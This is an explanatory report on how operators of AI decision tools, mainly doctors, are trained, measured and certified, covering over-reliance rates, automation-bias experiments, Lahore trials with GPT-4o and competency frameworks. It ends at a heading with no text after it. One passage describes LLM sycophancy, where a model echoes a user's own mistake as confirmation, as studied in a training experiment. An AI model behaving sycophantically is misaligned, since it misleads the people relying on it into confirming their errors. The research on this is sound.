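# Proficiency and certification of people who operate AI decision tools, and the role of domain experts in judging them

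## What does it mean to be proficient with an AI decision tool?

An AI decision tool is software that gives a person a classification, a risk score or a recommendation to use in a decision. A radiologist may use one to look for tumours on X-rays, and a police analyst may use one to compare faces. The person who uses the output, called the operator, can accept it or set it aside, so the quality of the decision depends on both the operator and the software.

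Proficiency means a demonstrated ability to make good decisions with a given tool in a given setting. This is narrower than being good at a field such as radiology or knowing a lot about AI. Certification is an organization's formal statement that a person has met a defined standard of proficiency. It is unsettled whether operators need certification, what a test should contain and who should judge the candidates. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

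England has just begun a three-year trial of AI in breast screening that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, 260,739 of them in the group with AI support. Screening detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.7 in the group without it.

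A radiologist using the German software first reads the mammogram without any marks from the tool. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the software has scored it as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and outlines the region. The radiologist, as the operator, must then either accept the alert and change the reading, or reject it. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues do not know how many of those rejections were right, and left the question to a follow-up two to three years later.

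These numbers depend on more than the radiologist. The developer, a company called Vara, built the models and updated them three times during the study. Calibrated thresholds determined how suspicious a mammogram had to look before an alert could appear. The screening site, which corresponds to the employer here, ran the consensus conference, a meeting where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to call a woman back for more tests. Any of these can cause a bad result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compared recall rates with and without AI in six studies and found no consistent change. Recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The reviewers attribute the difference to the threshold and to how each programme settles disagreements. A rise in recalls after a hospital installs a tool is therefore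 weak evidence that its radiologists use the tool badly.

### Three ways to divide the decision

The proficiency a person needs depends on how much of the decision the tool makes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three arrangements: the tool makes the decision, the tool passes the decision to a human expert, or a person uses the tool as an additional opinion.

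*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, without needing a doctor to read the images. Staff at ten US primary care practices photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and the software reported whether each patient had more than mild retinopathy. It detected 87.2% of the patients who did and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. The staff, who had never photographed an eye before, received four hours of training in taking the pictures, improving them when the software flagged their quality as too low, and submitting them.

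These operators had no diagnosis to accept or reject, so they could not over-rely on the tool in the usual sense. Their skill lay in taking the photographs. About 65% of participants got through the imaging protocol at the first attempt, while roughly a fifth needed three retries. Under this arrangement, most of the checking has to happen before anyone installs the tool, because nobody at the clinic will catch a wrong diagnosis when it is made.

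A tool that defers places almost the opposite demand on its operator, who needs strong unaided skill for a harder-than-average caseload. The German software gives an output only when its confidence is high. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, scored 1.5% as highly suspicious and gave no output on the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists in the study still read everything, but Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a version in which nobody reads the examinations tagged "normal". Detection stayed 16.7% above the control group and the reading workload fell by more than half, but that version would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those examinations. Under full deferral, an operator sees only the cases that the software could not settle and gets no advice on them.

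When a tool gives a second opinion, the operator has to judge the advice as well as the case, and the timing of the advice matters. The German alert comes after the radiologist has committed to a reading. Eisemann and colleagues credit this design with limiting automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight against other evidence. Many tools show their answer at the start, so the operator has to form an independent view with that answer already on the screen. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of how human second opinions affect people who already have AI advice, used this format because it is common in practice.

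The same kind of software can be used in more than one of these roles. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes how AI in British breast screening could replace one of the two human readers, support the readers, or sort out the low-risk cases. If it replaces a reader, the people who settle disagreements also become operators, because they have to weigh a machine's reading against a colleague's. Proficiency in one role does not show that a radiologist is proficient in another.

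### Literacy, training and permission to practise

Several terms in this field sound alike but establish different things. AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI can and cannot do, such as knowing that an image classifier may fail on pictures from an unfamiliar scanner. It helps people use any AI tool, but it doesn't show that they are proficient with a particular one.

Training is instruction, whether or not anyone checks the result. US device rules for retinal diagnostic software, reproduced in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), require a training programme on acquiring good images and a test of how that programme affects user performance. The test evaluates the programme before the product reaches the market, so it does not establish that a particular nurse can take a usable image.

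A certificate, unlike training, is a claim about the individual. The retinal trial used both. The clinic staff were trained, while the expert photographers who took the comparison images needed documented certification from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center before they could photograph any participant. Their certificates covered one imaging protocol, and a certificate for one AI tool would be similar.

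Credentialing is the process by which an employer checks a person and permits them to perform a task or use a tool in its workplace. For example, a hospital may review a radiologist's record before giving them access to an AI viewer. Licensing is legal permission from a public authority to practise a profession. A medical licence allows a physician to treat patients, but it is not evidence that the physician can tell a good alert from a bad one.

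### Four outcomes and two rates

When an operator uses a tool as a second opinion, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator accepts the output | Operator rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Comparing operators requires rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's *wrong* outputs that the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its *right* outputs that the operator rejects. Both are easy to miscalculate by dividing by the total number of cases. An operator who accepts six wrong outputs in a hundred cases has a serious problem if the tool was wrong ten times (a rate of 60%), and a much smaller one if it was wrong fifty times (12%).

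Both rates require knowledge of the truth, which daily practice often fails to supply. Take the German alerts, and count an alert as right only if doctors went on to confirm a cancer. The 1,077 acceptances then divide into 204 right alerts and 873 wrong ones. The 1,156 rejections cannot be divided yet. If every rejection was correct, radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 wrong alerts, an over-reliance rate of 43%, and their under-reliance rate was zero. Suppose instead that 50 of the rejected alerts marked real cancers. Over-reliance barely moves, to 44%, but under-reliance jumps to 50 out of 254, or 20%. (The 43% also sounds worse than it is. Accepting an alert sends the images to the consensus conference, and only 541 of the 1,077 acceptances ended in a recall.)

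Researchers also disagree about what should count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main approaches, each used in about ten. One looks only at the final decision, as the table above does. The other also records the person's answer before they see the advice. The two approaches differ when a person starts with a wrong answer, the tool gives the same wrong answer and the person keeps it. The first counts this as over-reliance. The second excludes it, because reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the tool already agreed (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

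Recording a person's first answer, before they see the tool's, makes two measures possible. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were right at first and the tool was wrong. The first answer also lets a trainer distinguish a radiologist who could not see a tumour from one who saw it but was persuaded by the tool to dismiss it, even though the outcome for the patient is the same. Trainers cannot make this distinction if the tool shows its answer at the start.

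### From the two rates to accuracy

The two rates combine with the tool's own accuracy in a short formula. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate. Then

accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

The first term counts the cases where the tool is right and the operator follows it, and the second counts those where the tool is wrong and the operator rejects its advice. *Does More Advice Help?* uses the same identity when it treats following correct advice and departing from wrong advice as equivalent to decision accuracy.

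Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and the operator rejects 5% of its right outputs. In 1,000 cases, the tool is right 900 times, and the operator accepts 855 of those outputs. If the operator also accepts 60 of the 100 wrong outputs (*o* = 0.60) and rejects the other 40, the total number of correct decisions is 895. Accuracy is 0.895, slightly worse than the tool alone. If the operator accepts only 30 wrong outputs (*o* = 0.30), accuracy rises to 0.925.

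More generally, the operator improves accuracy only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *au*, that is, when the errors caught outnumber the right outputs rejected. In this example the break-even over-reliance rate is 0.55. The condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, an operator who rejects 5% of its right outputs lowers accuracy even if they catch every error.

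The formula assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong output then finds the right answer. This is always true when only two answers are possible, but it can be far from true when there are many, as in a choice among twenty diagnoses. If the operator with *o* = 0.30 finds the right answer after only half of the correct rejections, accuracy drops from 0.925 to 0.890, which is no better than the tool alone.

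It also gives every error the same weight, which is poorly suited to screening. Only about 6 in 1,000 of the German women were diagnosed with cancer, so a reader who called every mammogram normal would be more than 99% accurate while missing every cancer. An assessor can avoid this problem by calculating *a*, *u* and *o* separately for patients with and without the disease.

### Why acceptance rates and trust ratings fall short

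*u* and *o* are hard to obtain. Software can more easily log how often an operator agrees with it, and NIST suggests that data on how often people overrule AI output may be worth collecting, but an acceptance rate alone reveals little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The acceptance rate is the same whether the person overrides exactly the wrong outputs, which makes joint accuracy 100%, or overrides only right ones, which makes it 33.3%.

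In the worked example, one operator accepts 91.5% of all outputs and the other accepts 88.5%. A manager reading those figures would think the two operators were similar, although one makes the tool's results worse and the other improves them.

Trust questionnaires measure proficiency even less directly, because trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that trust and reliance are not linearly related, because people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. A tired radiologist may go along with alerts while doubting them. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore calls for evaluations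 of AI-assisted decisions to measure objective performance and recovery from errors alongside ratings of confidence and trust.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment that compared people's measured over-reliance with their score on a scale of "relatedness to AI", which included questions about trust. The correlation was 0.22, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in over-reliance. The score also correlated with accuracy, at 0.26. One likely reason is that people who follow a tool that is usually right get better results overall but also accept more of its mistakes. A person with a high score can therefore make good decisions, over-rely on the tool, or both.

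## Does the operator make a difference, and does training help?

Operators differ a great deal in how often a wrong output misleads them. In most experiments, less experienced people follow bad advice more often, although experienced people sometimes fail to use good advice. There is less evidence on AI training. Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, have run three randomized trials, but every doctor in them had taken a course in using AI, so the results do not show what the courses achieved.

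### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. There was no real AI, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

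When the AI tool's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the mammograms right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got 45.5% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the inexperienced 19.8%. A hospital that tested these radiologists only on cases where the tool was correct would have seen almost no difference between them.

Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* includes that comparison. In it, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30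 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Working alone, the three groups did about equally well on these scans, but they differed in how they responded to a false mark. There were only thirty readings per group, but the order of the groups is the same as in the mammography experiment.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists). A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from that. Each resident saw only one version of a case.

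The ten residents in their first three years of training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. In the malignant cases, their correct choices fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, did about equally well with either kind of estimate (90.7% and 89.3%).

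The junior residents had some doubts about the misleading estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was sensible and 3 when it was misleading. For the advanced residents, it fell from 5 to 1. The advanced residents probably resisted the misleading estimates partly because they knew more about breast imaging, since they also did better when the estimate was sensible. The residents read written descriptions, so the experiment does not show how well they would have resisted a bad estimate while searching an actual image.

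Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found the sharpest contrast, but in the smallest numbers. They gave 21 clinicians four children's records each and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision in none of four cases, and fully trained clinicians did so in four of six. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but one more correct decision by a trainee would have raised the trainees' accuracy from 0% to 25%.

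One of these cases is more telling because the researchers accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Only two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same record without the software.

| Operators | Accuracy when the tool was right | Accuracy when the tool was wrong |
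|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues: clinicians in training | 68.8% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Fully trained clinicians | 56.3% (9 of 16) | 66.7% (4 of 6) |

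In the last two rows, the fully trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees when the autism software was right. The gap is only two decisions, so it could easily be chance, but a larger study outside medicine found the same pattern.

### When experience works against the operator

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it credited the student's effort. Everyone first studied a short guide to good praise, then judged five sets of 20 responses, one without AI and four with labels from GPT-4. The researchers selected the cases so that the AI was right in 80% of them.

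When shown only the AI's label, the tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the lay people, but they also rejected more correct ones.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Right labels were four times as common as wrong ones, so the tutors' scepticism lost them more correct answers than it gained. Across all five sets, the tutors scored 71.2% and the lay people 74.7%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label. If both groups' habits had stayed the same, the tutors would have outscored the lay people only with a tool that was right less than about 57% of the time.

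The set without AI also shows how much the AI contributed to the apparent over-reliance. The cases that the AI got wrong were hard, and people working alone also got many of them wrong (51.6% for tutors and 53.6% for lay people). Seeing the AI's wrong label raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people. Without a measurement of unaided performance, an assessor would have attributed all of these errors to the AI.

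Experience does not always involve this trade-off. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on middle-ear infections, with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate.

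One possible explanation is that the experienced doctors were better at the task itself, whereas the tutors were no better than lay people at judging praise on their own. Someone who can tell independently whether the advice is right doesn't have to choose between trusting and suspecting it. The aneurysm readings don't fit this explanation neatly, because the very experienced readers had no advantage when working alone but still resisted the false marks.

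People within the same group also differed widely. Across all five sets, the tutors' individual over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points, about twice the gap between the average tutor and the average lay person. Some of this variation is chance, because each person judged only 20 cases that the AI got wrong. With that few cases, even people of identical ability would show a standard deviation of about 11 points. The remaining variation suggests that some tutors were much easier to mislead than others with the same training. Job titles and years of service are therefore a poor substitute for testing each person.

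### Three trials in Lahore

If experience helps, a course might offer some of the same protection. The Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) has run three trials with doctors who had taken one. In each trial, doctors worked through up to six written descriptions of patients, called vignettes, in about 75 minutes. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and sensible next steps.

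#### Access to GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of GPT-4o with doctors trained to use LLMs. Half could use GPT-4o alongside their usual resources, such as medical websites, and the other half had only those resources. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 42.6%. The difference was 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the gain did not come from spending longer.

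GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it. The doctors still beat the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said that in those cases the AI appeared to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's context. In many of the others, the doctors must have left out or overruled something that GPT-4o had right.

The doctors in both groups had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognize AI errors. The 27.5-point difference therefore measures how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained less, or just as much. The trial therefore cannot support the conclusion in its abstract that the result underscores the need for AI education, though such education may be needed.

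An earlier trial, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), cannot supply the missing comparison. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped in that trial: doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Poor prompting skills are one proposed explanation, and the Lahore course taught prompting. However, doctors without AI scored only 43% in Lahore, so doctors there had much more room to improve. The doctors, the cases and the version of GPT-4 also differed between the trials. Any of these differences could explain why the Lahore doctors gained so much more.

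#### Seeded errors

A second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors notice ChatGPT's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They received ChatGPT's recommendations on six vignettes but did not have to read them. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received the recommendations unaltered.

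The doctors who received seeded errors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These doctors also did worse on the final diagnosis alone, scoring 76.1% against 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six vignettes, and only three had wrong advice. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the vignettes with wrong advice by about 28 points on average. Even that figure includes doctors who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

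The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after twenty hours of training that included critical evaluation. It does not show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more, or fewer if the course had made the trained doctors more comfortable with ChatGPT.

It also doesn't show that flawed AI is worse than no AI, because every doctor had access to AI. Its scores can't be compared with those from the access trial, because doctors with unaltered recommendations reached 84.9% in this trial, while doctors using GPT-4o reached only 71.4% in the access trial. The gap between the 73.3% here and the 42.6% that doctors scored without GPT-4o in the access trial is therefore not evidence that bad advice is better than none.

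GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one could produce a larger gain in the access trial. The model's age matters less in the seeded-error trial, because the researchers chose the mistakes. But that trial gave wrong advice in half of the vignettes, which is more than a doctor would expect from a good tool, and people may respond differently when errors are rare.

#### A warning on the screen

The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a change to what doctors saw on screen. All 72 trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six. Half also saw a "nudge", a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

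According to the trial's protocol, a line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a traffic light next to each recommendation showed three LLMs' average confidence that it was right. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the loss in the seeded-error trial.

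This kind of traffic light reminds doctors to be careful and also gives them a second opinion from other models. If those models had low confidence in the seeded errors, the red lights showed doctors where to look. An LLM's own errors may be harder to flag this way, because similar models can make the same mistake with high confidence. The 7.6 points may therefore overstate the nudge's effect in a clinic.

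Like the other two, this trial cannot show whether training helps, because every participant needed at least ten hours of instruction to enter. It does show that trained doctors still had room to improve, and that a change to the software could provide some of that improvement without further teaching.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

One objection to the seeded-error trial is that its result is not specific to AI. Wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, and a mistaken opinion from a senior colleague may also mislead a doctor. On this view, the doctors in Lahore erred because they were given wrong information, not because of automation bias.

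The trial cannot separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of its coming from an AI. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists two groups, and both received recommendations from ChatGPT. A third group could have read the same mistakes under a specialist's name. If those doctors had also lost about 14 points, the harm would have come from the bad advice itself. A much smaller loss would have shown that doctors defer to AI in particular.

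Some newer evidence favours the reply. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the advice at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This suggests that doctors don't give AI extra weight, though they may still be better at spotting mistakes from one source than from the other.

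Sánchez also cautions in the review that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

What a course should teach depends on whether doctors are too trusting of AI specifically or of any fluent advice. Lessons about how AI fails are a sensible remedy for the first problem. For the second, doctors may gain more from practice in reaching their own diagnosis first and checking every opinion against the evidence. A proficiency test should count an accepted mistake in both cases, because the distinction makes no difference to the patient.

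### Trials that vary the training itself

Only one change to the seeded-error trial would be needed to measure the effect of a course. Researchers could randomly assign half the doctors to take the course before the test and half after it, and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The difference between the groups' results would be the effect of the course.

Such a trial would have to report performance separately for right and wrong advice. A course that only makes people suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, as scepticism did for the tutors. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a course reduces over-reliance from 60% to 40% of the cases where the tool is wrong. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but that gain is lost if under-reliance rises by just over two points.

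Some researchers have randomized AI-literacy training but measured other outcomes. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise called LLMimic, in which people play the part of an LLM going through training. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 in the control group. The difference is moderate, at a little over half a standard deviation.

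Trust in AI fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The researchers suggest this may be because both activities discussed AI's limitations. The exercise raised how much people thought they knew, but there was little sign that it had an extra effect on trust. Neither measure shows whether participants would catch a wrong output, and a general fall in trust could make them reject more correct outputs.

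*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk et al., 2026) comes closer to what a certifying body would need, because it measures the quality of people's decisions. Participants ranked items for survival scenarios with help from GPT-4o, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of experts before and after the training. Everyone watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy, the tendency of an LLM to agree with its user. The experimental group then watched a second video that taught them in more depth how to notice sycophancy and gave them five prompting strategies.

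Everyone received at least a basic warning, so this design measures only what the extra instruction added. It also concerns a different weakness from the one in the Lahore trials. A sycophantic LLM repeats the user's own mistake, and the user may take that agreement as confirmation. Someone who has learned to be wary when the AI *disagrees* with them would get no cue, because the AI agrees.

Courses for medical students are also under development. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. A pilot can show that the format is workable, but showing that the lecture changes how students respond to wrong advice would require a comparison group that skips it.

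*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 140 studies, names training among the factors on which the benefits of AI depended, but it gives no figure for how much training contributes. About 86% of the studies reported positive results, though the studies overall mostly used short-term measures of performance on a task. As a scoping review, it maps what researchers have studied and does not estimate a combined effect.

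### Learning about errors from experience

A course can tell people that a tool makes mistakes or show them where the mistakes occur. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) bears on this choice. It reports a controlled study that compared five ways of informing 272 participants about an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

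This makes sense because an operator has to decide whether to trust each output. Knowing that a tool is right 90% of the time doesn't help the operator identify the wrong outputs, but knowing that it often fails on a particular kind of case is a reason to check the next such case more carefully.

The Lahore nudge combined a statement of overall accuracy with a traffic-light signal for each case. Wang's result suggests that the traffic light accounted for most of the effect, but the Lahore researchers tested the two parts only together, so their trial cannot confirm this.

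The participants in Wang's study made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. Wang takes this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a tool through exposure rather than explanation. The conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment, which compared different kinds of information on a screen, not a lecture with supervised practice.

Two of the experiments on experience showed people a run of correct AI suggestions before the first mistake, as a product demonstration might, which could encourage them to rely on the tool too much. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten mammograms on which every suggestion was correct. Chen and colleagues made sure the AI was right on the first five cases in each set so that participants would not lose confidence in it. A course could instead introduce the tool's typical failures at the start. Neither study varied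 the order, so how much over-reliance this would prevent is untested.

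## What must an operator know and be able to do?

A course or test has to start from a list of what a proficient operator knows and does. Medical educators have published many such lists, called competency frameworks. Four recent ones cover much the same topics, but they are based on expert opinion and earlier papers. None of the four projects tested whether people with the listed skills make better decisions.

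### Where the lists come from

*AI Competency* (Tsuei, 2026), an editorial in JMIR Medical Education, sorts the skills educators have proposed into five domains: AI fundamentals, ethics and law, data management, evaluation of AI tools, and use in patient care. It then arranges them in three levels. Trainees learn how the tools work, then how to use them, and finally how to choose the right one for a clinical problem.

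*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the skills by job, in a framework for clinicians who use LLMs. Tier 1 is for the whole workforce and covers writing prompts, supervising AI agents, checking outputs, protecting privacy and telling patients when AI is involved. Tier 2 is for "superusers", who judge how well a system performs overall and for different groups of patients. Tier 3 is for leaders who write policy and oversee updates. Cao and colleagues based the tiers on a narrative synthesis of earlier research and their own analysis of what LLMs can do.

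*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 items, including protecting patient data, changing an AI-suggested plan that conflicts with clinical reality, and accepting that the physician bears final responsibility. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts rates proposed items over several rounds. The experts scored each item's importance from 1 to 5. To stay on the list, an item needed a mean score of at least 4 and scores that did not vary too widely, and all 21 items met both conditions.

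In the systematic review *AI in the Health Sector*, Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano (2025) counted how often each skill appeared in seven papers selected from 2,457 records.

| Topic | Tsuei | Cao and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Gazquez-Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI models work | Foundational level | No separate item | Included | 6 of 7 papers |
| Ethics, law and privacy | Advanced level | Privacy and consent for everyone, policy for leaders | Included | 5 of 7 papers |
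| Judging a tool's overall performance | Most advanced level | Superusers | Preference for validated tools | 3 of 7 papers |
| Checking a single output | No separate domain | Everyone | Included | Part of AI fundamentals |
| Explaining AI to patients | No separate domain | Everyone | Included | 3 of 7 papers, together with teamwork |

Checking a single output is the skill most closely related to the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, but two of the four lists do not include it as a separate topic.

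### Agreement is weak evidence

A skill that appears in six of seven papers is popular among people who write about AI in medicine, but that doesn't show that it helps anyone catch a wrong output. The lists are also not fully independent. Tsuei cites the review by Gazquez-Garcia and colleagues, as do Cao and colleagues, and Tsuei also cites a Turkish Delphi study that was one of the seven papers in that review.

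The Chinese consensus has the most formal method, but it measures only agreement among experts. After the rating rounds, Gong and colleagues weighted each item by how important experts judged it relative to the others. According to the main text, the top five were keeping the physician in charge of diagnosis, understanding the basics and limits of AI, accepting final responsibility, identifying bias in AI diagnoses, and choosing tools prudently. Only two of these appear in the abstract's top five. The paper also gives the panel size as 32 in some places and 51 in others, so the exact ranking deserves little confidence.

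Three of the five priorities in the main text are attitudes, which are hard to use as a standard of proficiency. A doctor can believe that physicians should lead and still accept a false mark on a scan. The junior residents tested by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubted the misleading risk estimates but still did badly with them.

Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues (2022) found little evidence on the competencies clinicians need to use AI tools. *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* reports their search for US studies from 2009 to 2020 that described AI in clinical practice and measured at least one aspect of clinicians' competence. Only four of the 3,476 records qualified. The four studies covered knee scans, diabetic eye disease, summarizing patient records and handing over patients in intensive care. Only one mentioned training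 users, and none specified that users needed a basic understanding of AI. Many of the excluded studies had compared an AI tool with clinicians, which reveals little about what a clinician needs in order to work with one. The criteria were strict, as the researchers acknowledge, and a looser search would have found more studies.

Later lists are more detailed. In *What and when*, Simoni, Pereira and colleagues (2026) set out seven competencies and 37 learning objectives for medical students, with a suggested year of study for each. Fourteen first-year students and two professors at a Spanish university drew up and rated the objectives. Ten outside experts then reviewed them and added a competency on critically appraising AI's strengths, limitations, risks and bias. In *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, Park, Han and colleagues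 (2026) interviewed 13 experts, mostly from Korean medicine, dentistry and industry, and separated the skills of people who use AI from those of people who develop it or lead its adoption. They call the result a starting point that still needs validation.

Measurement of operators' competence has lagged. *Development of AI competencies within the medical curriculum*, a systematic review, found that the evidence was largely descriptive and often relied on students' own reports of what they had learned. Experiments on AI assistance measure decisions, but *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* notes an earlier criticism that they lack a well-defined framework of clinical competence.

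In principle, researchers could join the two without much difficulty by measuring one listed skill, such as recognizing a biased output, and then checking whether people who have it accept fewer seeded errors without rejecting more correct advice. Cao and colleagues propose similar trials for their own framework, to link each tier to behaviour such as catching errors and deferring safely.

### How much should operators know about how models work?

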